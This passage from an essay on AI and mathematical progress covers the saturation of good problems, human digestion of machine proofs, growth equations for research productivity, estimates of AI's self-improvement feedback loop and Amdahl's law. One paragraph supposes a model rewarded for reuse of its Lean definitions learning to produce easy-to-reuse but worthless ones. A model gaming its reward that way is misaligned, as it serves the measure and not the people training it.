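An earlier advance on prime gaps shows what mathematicians might lose in such a rush. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are less than 70 million apart. A public collaboration that Tao helped lead reduced the figure to 4,680 within months. That November James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, brought it down to 600 with a different method, which later proved useful on other questions. If AI companies had reached 4,680 in the first week, Maynard might have given up on the subject. But a strong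 enough system might have found his method too. Stadlmann's case also depends on whether the companies' better numbers came from new methods or from pushing hers further.

A closer precedent, without computers, is William Thurston's work in the 1970s on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His paper *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) recalls that he proved a rapid series of theorems, and that within a few years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because he was cleaning it out. Graduate students stopped taking it up, though he thought plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained. When he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining how he thought and left more for others to prove, and the field grew.

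Mathematicians left Thurston's first subject before its problems ran out, and something similar could happen now on a larger scale. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt.

Tao also worries that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions. He wrote in September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, as he believed had just happened. If mathematicians became more secretive, there would be fewer good problems in public, even if people kept thinking of them in private.

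Tao's argument predicts saturation in the supply of good problems. AI's ability could go on rising, and so could its count of theorems, but more and more of those theorems would answer questions that nobody cared about. The Association for Human Mathematics already described the October release in similar terms. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*

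### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao and Yu Deng, published a joint letter calling the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. In their view, solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. They called students and ideas the profession's most precious resources and wrote that training should develop people's ability to ask new questions as well as produce answers, according to Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*.

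The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, had already argued that mathematicians need expert knowledge to keep posing significant new questions, and that they often gain it through research they direct themselves. If today's students miss that experience, the supply of problems could shrink a generation later, when they would have been posing the questions.

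In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the differences between successive cubes: 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those are 12, 18, 24, which rise by 6 each time. He never found a proof, but he discovered that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always ends in the constant *n*!, which later helped him understand polynomials better.

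Gowers objects to the letter's ranking of goals. He writes that some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

His objection makes little difference to the argument about supply, because both groups need good problems, but it affects what counts as saturation. 2026 was an extraordinary year for someone who mainly wants solutions, but someone who wants understanding may still be waiting for most of its benefits.

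Daniel Litt wrote about the same crisis in an August essay, "The End of Mathematics", but he is "broadly optimistic that mathematics will survive and flourish" (quoted in Kasirzadeh, 2026, *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*), provided that universities and journals redesign the institutions that reward good research and mathematicians put their own abilities to different uses. In a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried the same month, Litt also saw a chance of a world with no high-quality mathematical research, in which human expertise is "totally lost". Saturation would then result from institutional decay, which mathematicians can still prevent.

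### Theorems, definitions and checklists

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that theorems were never the main product of mathematics. For example, he considers Theorem 0.5 in one of his unpublished papers his second-best result, though it was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it simple to express. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book. His reputation, however, came from settling a well-known conjecture, which one of the definitions helped him do.

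Bessis says that the profession gives the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems and gives no credit for definitions. This made some sense when proofs were so hard that people could usually find them only by building new concepts. *Math after AI* (2026) adds the practical reason that solving an open problem is the easiest way to show that work is both new and interesting. If machines can now find proofs without building concepts that people can use, counting theorems no longer measures the conceptual work that Bessis values. He would expect theorems to become easy to produce while good definitions stayed scarce, at least until AI can produce those too.

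Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two models of mathematical progress. In the checklist model, progress means solving a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. In the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended, and for now its course depends partly on human purposes, desires and experience.

If mathematics is a checklist of problems, progress on it saturates as it does on a benchmark. Once AI systems have solved the last Millennium problem, the score stops rising, which shows only that the list was finite. Under the generative model, there is no last problem. Kasirzadeh's distinction explains why people can look at the same results and disagree about whether mathematics is ending. It doesn't settle whether AI can take part in the open-ended kind of progress, which depends largely on whether AI can ask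 good questions.

### Whether AI can pose good problems

Computers have produced conjectures for about forty years. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote a program called Graffiti, which compared numerical properties of networks and printed inequalities that held for every example it had stored. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points of a connected network, counted in links, is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. For four points linked in a row, the average is 1.67 and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, and other mathematicians published papers on many more of Graffiti's conjectures.

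In 2021 the mathematician Geordie Williamson and researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict one property of an algebraic object from another. They then looked at which parts of the data the network relied on, found a pattern, and turned it into a new conjecture worth proving.

Evidence about recent systems is thinner. Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026 that algorithms had sometimes come up with a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with little help from people. This shows that AI can pose a question it can answer, but a fruitful problem is usually one that nobody can answer yet and that leads people to new ideas. Models still struggled to identify the right questions, according to *Daniel Litt*, a September podcast (Li and Litt, 2026). Generating conjectures is one goal of an alliance of eight institutions that China launched in October with the Fields medallist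 Shing-Tung Yau.

Part of the difficulty is how developers train the models. A program can check a proof within minutes, but people may need decades to find out whether a conjecture was fruitful. A program could also count how often later Lean proofs reuse a model's definitions, and developers could reward the model for that. The model might then learn to produce definitions that are easy to reuse but not worth knowing. Tao makes a similar objection to counting solved problems, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

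If AI learns to pose good problems, the shortage of problems Tao describes may never occur, because the systems would find more questions in each answer and so raise σ in the formula. But people would still have to care about those questions, and nobody can care about thousands of new ones a year.

### Human understanding as a separate limit

Even with an endless supply of good problems, people may be unable to absorb the solutions. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". When proofs were scarce, finding one was the slowest step, and journals, prizes and careers developed around it. After a proof is found, somebody still has to verify it and explain it clearly, other mathematicians have to digest and accept it, and writers of textbooks and reference works have to fit it into the standard theory. AI has sped up finding and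 verifying proofs far more than the later stages, so Tao expects undigested results to pile up.

Suppose that AI systems prove 1,000 theorems a year and mathematicians can digest 100. If the systems proved 10,000, mathematicians would still digest only 100, although they could choose the best from a much larger pool. Usable knowledge would therefore grow only somewhat faster than before. On this argument, human attention limits how fast usable knowledge can grow, so its growth levels off however capable the systems become.

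Some proofs may be too long for anyone to digest. The 1936 result of Church and Turing implies that no computable formula can use the length of a provable statement to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If such a formula existed, a machine could determine whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to that limit, and Church and Turing had shown that no machine can determine this. So there are short statements whose shortest proofs nobody could read in a lifetime. Nobody knows whether these include any that mathematicians care about. The first proof that a machine finds may also be much longer than necessary, as the shortened version of the Riemann proof suggests.

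*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), an essay for students, holds that AI can assert new truths while adding almost nothing to collective understanding. Tao considers even a formally verified proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it. He also thinks that many applications become possible only after people have fully digested the underlying theory, and notes that AI's training data is the product of that digestion. If he is right, a backlog of undigested theorems could eventually hold back AI systems too, unless they can learn as much from raw Lean code as from digested mathematics.

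AI may be able to help with explaining as well as proving, and some evidence for this comes from January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro proved a version of Erdős problem 728 and Aristotle formalized the proof in Lean. Several people then used AI tools to translate the formal proof back into ordinary language, fill in gaps and connect it to earlier research. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao found an early draft "somewhat clunky", but after a few rounds of revision he judged it close to the standard of a research paper. He found the speed of this rewriting more interesting than the solution.

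A larger test came from First Proof, an independent project that collects research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. For its second batch, First Proof gave ten problems to four AI systems that used models publicly available in late May. Expert referees judged the solutions on correctness and writing, and seven problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. AI can therefore write readable proofs of moderately hard results, although people had already solved these problems.

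Tao expects AI's explanations to improve considerably, but he warns that they can be too smooth. In a human paper, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers which parts are difficult. If every step looks equally easy, the paper is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. He also thinks acceptance by other mathematicians is inherently slow and that authors can't optimise it. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, quotes Barry Mazur's phrase for this process, the "slow digestion of the salient points into our mathematical culture". As recently as May, Williamson felt he needed several slides to persuade his colleagues that language models were sometimes useful in research.

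Some kinds of results also depend more on human understanding than others. A new theorem in number theory may have no use until somebody understands it well enough to build on it, but a faster algorithm can be useful at once, because engineers can test and run it without knowing why it works. If the faster Fourier transform that OpenAI claimed in November is correct and practical, programmers could adopt it long before mathematicians understand the proof.

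## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better

Even if mathematicians never run out of good problems, each one may take more work than the last. Research has been getting harder for decades in fields as different as computer chips and corn. AI adds a great deal of research effort, but its gains will continue only if that effort keeps up with the rising difficulty.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

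The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared how fast various technologies improved with how much research went into them. Dividing one by the other gives research productivity:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so money spent on equipment also counts as research effort. Transistor density on computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen 18-fold, or by about 7% a year.

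Research has also become less productive in other fields. Research effort on better corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept growing at roughly 2% a year or less. Effort on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, and the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell about fivefold. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in growth, and research productivity has halved roughly every thirteen years.

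These figures depend on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling added about 2,000 transistors to a chip in the early 1970s and billions in 2014, so each researcher was adding far more transistors than before. Economists use percentages because steady percentage growth has made people steadily richer. "Harder to find" therefore means that a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth, not that discoveries are about to stop.

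### A growth equation with three outcomes

Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind that study, published the standard equation for this in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, d*A*/d*t* is the new knowledge added per year, *L* is research effort, and δ is a constant that converts effort into knowledge. The exponent λ describes how output changes as more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the output. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the output, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if past discoveries mainly help researchers make new ones, and negative if new discoveries get harder because the easy ones have already been made.

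Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of knowledge:

$$g = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{\phi-1}$$

If φ is below 1, growth slows as knowledge accumulates unless effort rises to make up for it.

Suppose that effort grows steadily at a rate *n*. The growth rate *g* can stay constant only if *L*^λ grows exactly as fast as *A*^(1 − φ), which requires λ*n* = (1 − φ)*g*. Therefore

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

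With λ = 1 and φ = −2, for example, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to sustain 1% annual growth in knowledge. The number of researchers doesn't appear in this formula, so in the long run knowledge grows no faster with a million researchers than with a thousand, if both numbers rise at the same rate.

Now suppose that effort jumps tenfold once and then goes back to growing at 3% a year. Solving the growth-rate equation for *A* gives

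$$A = \left(\frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{g}\right)^{1/(1-\phi)}$$

In the long run *g* returns to 1%, so the jump leaves knowledge higher by a factor of 10^(λ/(1 − φ)). With the same values, this is the cube root of 10, or about 2.2. That is a one-off lift, but for years it looks like something better:

| Years after the jump | Growth of knowledge per year | Knowledge compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
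| 0 | 10% | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.5 times |
| 25 | 1.7% | 1.8 times |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.1 times |

A one-off lift can also be large if the jump in effort is large enough. A thousandfold jump would raise knowledge tenfold.

The outcome changes if knowledge itself adds to research effort, as it does when researchers discover how to build better AI researchers. If effort is proportional to knowledge, so that *L* = *cA*, the growth rate becomes

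$$g = \delta\,c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda+\phi-1}$$

Growth then accelerates if λ + φ is above 1, stays constant if the sum is 1, and slows if it is below 1. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, the sum is −1, so growth slows even though each discovery adds to the effort behind the next.

A feedback loop this weak is still worth having if effort also grows from outside, for example because investors pay for more computers. Let outside effort grow at rate *n*, and let a 1% rise in knowledge add θ% to effort on top of that. Then

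$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}\times\frac{1}{1-s}, \qquad s = \frac{\lambda\theta}{1-\phi}$$

*s* measures the strength of the loop, and the formula holds as long as *s* is below 1. If *s* is 0.5, the loop doubles the growth that outside effort would produce alone. If *s* is above 1, growth accelerates even if outside effort stays fixed.

AI therefore brings lasting growth if research effort keeps growing, through outside funding or a strong enough feedback loop, and a one-time boost if it doesn't.

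### How steep the diminishing returns are

The value of φ varies widely between fields. If λ is 1, then 1 − φ equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in *A*. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. For the American economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while *A* grew by a little over 1.5%, so 1 − φ is about 3 and φ is about −2, the value used in the examples above.

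Chips therefore had quite mild diminishing returns, even though they are the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find. The number of researchers had to grow 18-fold, but chip density rose more than a millionfold. Forecasting AI's effect on a field requires that field's φ, which can't be calculated from a fall in research productivity without also knowing how much *A* grew. Nobody can calculate φ for mathematics, because there is no agreed way to measure how much mathematical knowledge has grown.

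*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) argues that the usual estimates of φ are too low because they treat new researchers as equal to earlier ones. The share of American workers who do research has tripled since the 1960s, mainly because many more people went to college.

Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from earnings because they couldn't observe it directly. Researchers who moved to other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. Earnings among graduates also became more spread out as colleges expanded. From patterns like these, they estimated that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, which is towards the upper end of the range Noah Smith cites.

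A fall of that size lowers the growth of real research effort by about 1.2 percentage points a year. Since less effort than economists had assumed produced the same knowledge, the diminishing returns must be milder. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that long-run growth would be 1.85 times as high as earlier models implied, a difference of about half a percentage point a year. Their correction would change an estimate of φ = −2 to about −0.6, so a tenfold increase in effort would raise knowledge by a factor of 4.1 instead of 2.2.

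Earnings are an imperfect measure of scientific ability, since a mathematician who moves to a bank may earn more for less original work. Lower ability can also account for only a factor of two, a small part of the fall in research productivity across the economy. Correcting for ability still matters for AI, because extra copies of a model are as able as the first.

### How strong AI's feedback loop is

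A new theorem about prime numbers does little to improve the next AI model, but a better training method makes later models cheaper or more capable, including models that search for better training methods. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this the software feedback loop. If φ in the growth equation is low enough, even a laboratory with no human staff would slow down, because each improvement would make the next one harder by more than it added to the laboratory's abilities. The loop therefore might not lead to the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

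The most careful attempt to measure the loop so far is by nine economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, break its strength into three factors that have to multiply to more than 1. Their estimates give

$$s \approx 1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.6$$

The first factor is the return to research, λ/(1 − φ). They set it at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they put at about 9% based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. The third is the gain in AI ability from better algorithms, which is about 4.5 points on the index for each doubling of efficiency.

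With the other two factors fixed, the loop would sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. The current estimate is 9%, so Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is not accelerating on its own at present, though they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising. At the pace Epoch measured, the leading models gain 16 points in about 14 months. That would make AI researchers four times as productive at 9% a point, and more than nine times as productive at 15%.

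In July, two of the nine wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The result is sensitive to its inputs. By another estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure raises the return to research to 2.1 and the strength of the loop to 1.2, which would mean that the acceleration had already started.

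Epoch's index is some evidence against the higher figure. Developers have increased training compute four- to fivefold a year. The index rose by about 14 points a year, but it should have risen by about 25 if algorithms had also improved tenfold a year, or about 17 if they had improved threefold.

### What the laboratories report

The AI companies have better data than any outside economist, but most of what they publish is about activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people first wrote all the company's code, then used chatbots for short pieces of it, and later had agents write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of the code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and output per person has risen eightfold.

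Lines of code are a poor measure of research because an agent can write ten lines where one would do. When asked about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them roughly four times as productive, which is half the increase in lines of code. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are bad at judging how much a tool speeds them up, so even the lower figures could be too high.

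OpenAI's figures measure inputs to research. In July the company reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart from another OpenAI report, which Willison reproduces, shows that the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, spending over 250 working days would total $150,000, about what a researcher might earn in a year.

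These numbers show that OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful enough to pay for. But in the growth equation, their use of the agents counts as a large increase in research effort. If algorithms don't improve correspondingly faster, the return to research is lower and the loop is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

In a guest post on Noah Smith's newsletter in September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam looked at how much research the models can do unaided. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to an *s* of 0.1 to 0.2. He expects AI to improve very fast compared with other technologies. But unless somebody makes a major conceptual breakthrough, he expects it to face diminishing returns, even if it starts doing research on its own.

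OpenAI's records of its own research tasks support part of his case. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. At that rate, a model that never noticed its own mistakes would complete a day's work of 32 such tasks without an error less than 1% of the time. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the task length for a comparable success rate was about 15 minutes. July's results were no better than the average for the year to date.

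Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. Researchers may also have handed over harder work as the models improved, which would hide progress. The records stop in July, but spending on agents rose most steeply in August, when Willison guesses OpenAI's staff had just got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

A chart from Anthropic shows the company's models taking part in or leading more than 90% of research and development tasks, but the company reported no case in which a model completed such a task entirely on its own. A strong feedback loop doesn't require full autonomy, however, since a model that makes people four times as productive also speeds up development of the next model.

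The two estimates of *s* differ by a factor of three to six. Noah Smith, who published Naam's estimate, is agnostic about it and thinks it necessarily rests on many assumptions. Both estimates put the loop below the level at which it would sustain itself, but they imply different growth over the next few years. At 0.6, the loop multiplies growth from outside effort by 2.5, while at 0.1 to 0.2 it adds only about 10% to 25% to it.

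This matters because spending on computing can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. If *s* rose from 0.6 to 0.8 in the meantime, the multiplier would rise from 2.5 to 5, enough to offset a halving in the growth of outside effort. If *s* stayed at 0.6, that halving would also halve the rate of progress.

### What could weaken or strengthen the loop

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others, and that this will produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model has two steps that each take half the computing. If AI makes one step a thousand times as efficient, the total computing falls by just under half, and further work on that step gains almost nothing. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

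They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. A feedback loop that relied mainly on checkable work could speed up mathematics without helping much with most other jobs.

AI research is also limited by the computing available for experiments, because testing an idea for a better training method means training models. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If ideas are useless without experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far additional researchers can make up for scarce computing. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but their results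 were inconclusive. Pure mathematics needs few such experiments, though they are still needed to improve the models that find proofs.

Noah Smith's economic loop, in which discoveries raise income that pays for more computing, could strengthen the software loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the two loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In a simulation based on recent trends, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

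That simulation's result depends mostly on its assumption of full automation, and nothing the laboratories have published suggests that they have automated their research fully. The economic part of the loop also looks weak outside the AI industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. The economic part is much stronger within the industry, where AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though investors still fund much of their spending.

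Infinite growth is a property of the equation, not a forecast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because they let improvements feed back continuously, whereas a real laboratory has to finish a better AI model before it can use it. Under the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², starting from *A* = 1, continuous feedback makes *A* infinite after one unit of time. If the feedback happens once per unit, *A* goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, which is much faster than exponential growth but finite on every date. For *A* to become infinite, the time each round of improvement takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

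The speed of recent progress does little to decide between these views. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research in a single number, like the reproduction number of an epidemic. In its model, AI can improve rapidly without amplifying itself, and it can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. Effort from outside the feedback loop could account for the recent pace. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review article by the team behind the six-year simulation, notes that the total stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022.

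### Whether a successful method narrows the search

All these models treat research effort as a quantity and leave out how varied it is. Ten thousand researchers will probably discover more if each tries a different approach than if they all refine the same one. Lu, Bao and colleagues argued in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (October 2026) that AI research is losing this variety because its methods work so well.

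A study of 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 measured how unevenly researchers' attention was spread over keywords each year. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly everything. The coefficient was flat until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By 2025 it had risen from 0.26 to 0.33. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to more than 55% over the same years. Authors changed their main field about 919,000 times, and 54% of those changes were moves into AI.

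That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study sorts papers into only three fields, AI, systems and theory, and AI is now the largest. Many of the moves would be into AI even if people changed fields at random. AI also gained more people than it lost in every year of the data, which is better evidence.

Lu and colleagues then tried to count ideas. They treated a noun in a title or abstract as an active idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as no longer active after three years below that level. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer, but declined after each jump. The number of active ideas followed an S-curve in each period, with a higher ceiling each time, and then fell modestly after AlexNet and severely after the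 transformer. They report a similar cycle in structural biology after two major advances, an improved form of electron microscopy and the protein-folding program AlphaFold.

If this is right, each breakthrough in AI makes the next one harder to find, for a reason unrelated to how many discoveries remain. But the evidence for the shrinking cycles is weak. The curve has six adjustable parameters, and for 2012 to 2017 it is fitted to only about six yearly counts. A curve that flexible will match almost any short series, so its ceiling means little. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the years since 2022 are too few for a definite claim about language models.

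*Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that nouns are an imperfect measure of concepts, since researchers can describe a new method in old words or spread a fashionable term without discovering anything. The data also leave out most of the unpublished research inside companies, where much of the recent progress in AI happened. And the study can't separate the effect of the transformer from the effects of the money and computing that arrived at the same time. The rise in concentration since 2017 is well supported, but the claim that it will delay the next breakthrough is a plausible guess.

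They also simulated one way a field could narrow further. Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. In a model with 100 scientists, five of them very prolific, this rule gave the five more influence, and the accepted papers clustered around their interests. The model assumes that reviewers prefer work like their own, so it illustrates a risk but gives little evidence of how large the risk is.

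In the growth equation, λ falls when researchers crowd into the same approach. If λ falls from 1 to 0.5 and φ is −2, a tenfold increase in research effort multiplies knowledge by 1.5 instead of 2.2. AIs doing research could increase this crowding, since thousands of copies of one model will tend to have the same ideas. But they could also reduce it, because a company can order some of its agents to spend months on unfashionable approaches, which would put a young scientist's career at risk.

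## Whether gains in mathematics carry over to the experimental sciences

A program can check a new proof within hours, but in most sciences somebody has to grow cells or treat patients before a result can be checked. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, thinks this is why AI's rapid progress may not continue far beyond mathematics. In a September 2026 Bloomberg column, which News India Times reprinted, he notes that AI has changed mathematics, programming and weather forecasting. All three have plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers, so a system can correct small errors before they build up. Curing cancer doesn't meet these conditions, because living things can take years to respond to an experiment.

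Slow feedback delays progress most when each attempt depends on the result of the previous one. A system that needs 20 rounds of correction finishes within a day if a program can check each attempt in minutes, but takes 40 years if each round requires a two-year study of patients, however capable the system is.

Mukunda concludes that people will use AI first where feedback is best, and that it will then face problems where extra intelligence speeds up the work less. AI's later gains could be slower but more valuable, since a cancer drug that arrives a year early could matter more than a hundred theorems.

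One of his examples is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, and the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for 80%. Shares of cost are only a rough guide to how much faster a project could go, because a cheap step can still hold up all the others.

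Weather forecasting is the most useful of his examples because it is about the physical world. Forecasters have decades of measurements and find out within days whether they were right. His distinction is therefore between fast and slow feedback, and some experimental work has fast feedback.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts most of this but still expects enormous gains. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he recommends asking how much and how soon being smarter helps with a given task. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and an AI system may similarly have to wait for data or for bacteria to grow. Mukunda quotes him on particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

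Amodei guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He attributes more than half of biology's progress to about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers, because the same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters, and because many could have been made sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it.

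Both reasons are weaker than they look. A scientist with one famous discovery gets a better laboratory and more money, which makes a second discovery more likely. Part of the CRISPR delay was a wait for data. Researchers needed enough virus genomes for comparison before they worked out in 2005 that the system might defend bacteria against viruses, and an experiment confirmed this in 2007. The tenfold figure also depends on the rest of biology speeding up. If the major discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole moves 5.5 times as fast.

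Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in a single year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take a minimum amount of time and must be repeated a certain number of times. He also counts the time only from when "powerful AI" exists. His definition, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will then stay just above the best humans for years. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that AI will probably help to build better AI, but he expects the effect to be modest because intelligence has diminishing returns.

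Amodei has repeated the forecast several times since. In January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the physical world and human institutions would slow progress most, and guessed that AI would surpass people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). In July 2026 he conceded to the news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress in a single year. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he blamed the limits of current systems, researchers' ability to use them, and the infrastructure around research. In August he said he expected early signs of progress from Anthropic's own work within months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

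On 10 November he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* notes that he said this in a video for investors shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale. The date is consistent with his earlier guesses, which put it 5 to 10 years after 2027, between 2032 and 2037. But the essay deserves more weight than a remark to prospective investors because it gives reasons that readers can examine.

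### Amdahl's law

Mukunda and Amodei differ mainly about how much of research is thinking. A rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl shows why that share matters so much. In 1967 Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The same reasoning applies to a research project. Let *p* be the share of the project's time that goes on thinking, and suppose that AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast. A project that took one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so

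$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 19.6 times |

If thinking takes 30% of a project's time, raising AI from 10 to 1,000 times human speed barely shortens the project, because the other 70% takes as long as before. The project's pace therefore levels off even as the AI keeps improving. Pure mathematics is close to 100% thinking, so it can gain far more.

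If thinking takes a fraction *p* of research time and AI speeds up nothing else, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). The tenfold speed-up Amodei forecasts would then require thinking to take at least 90% of the time. Noah Smith, who expects a golden age of science, writes on Noahpinion that the theory part of the cycle of theory and experiment is "typically short". AI can also speed up reading, planning and data analysis, but few laboratory scientists would say that these tasks and thinking together take 90% of their time.

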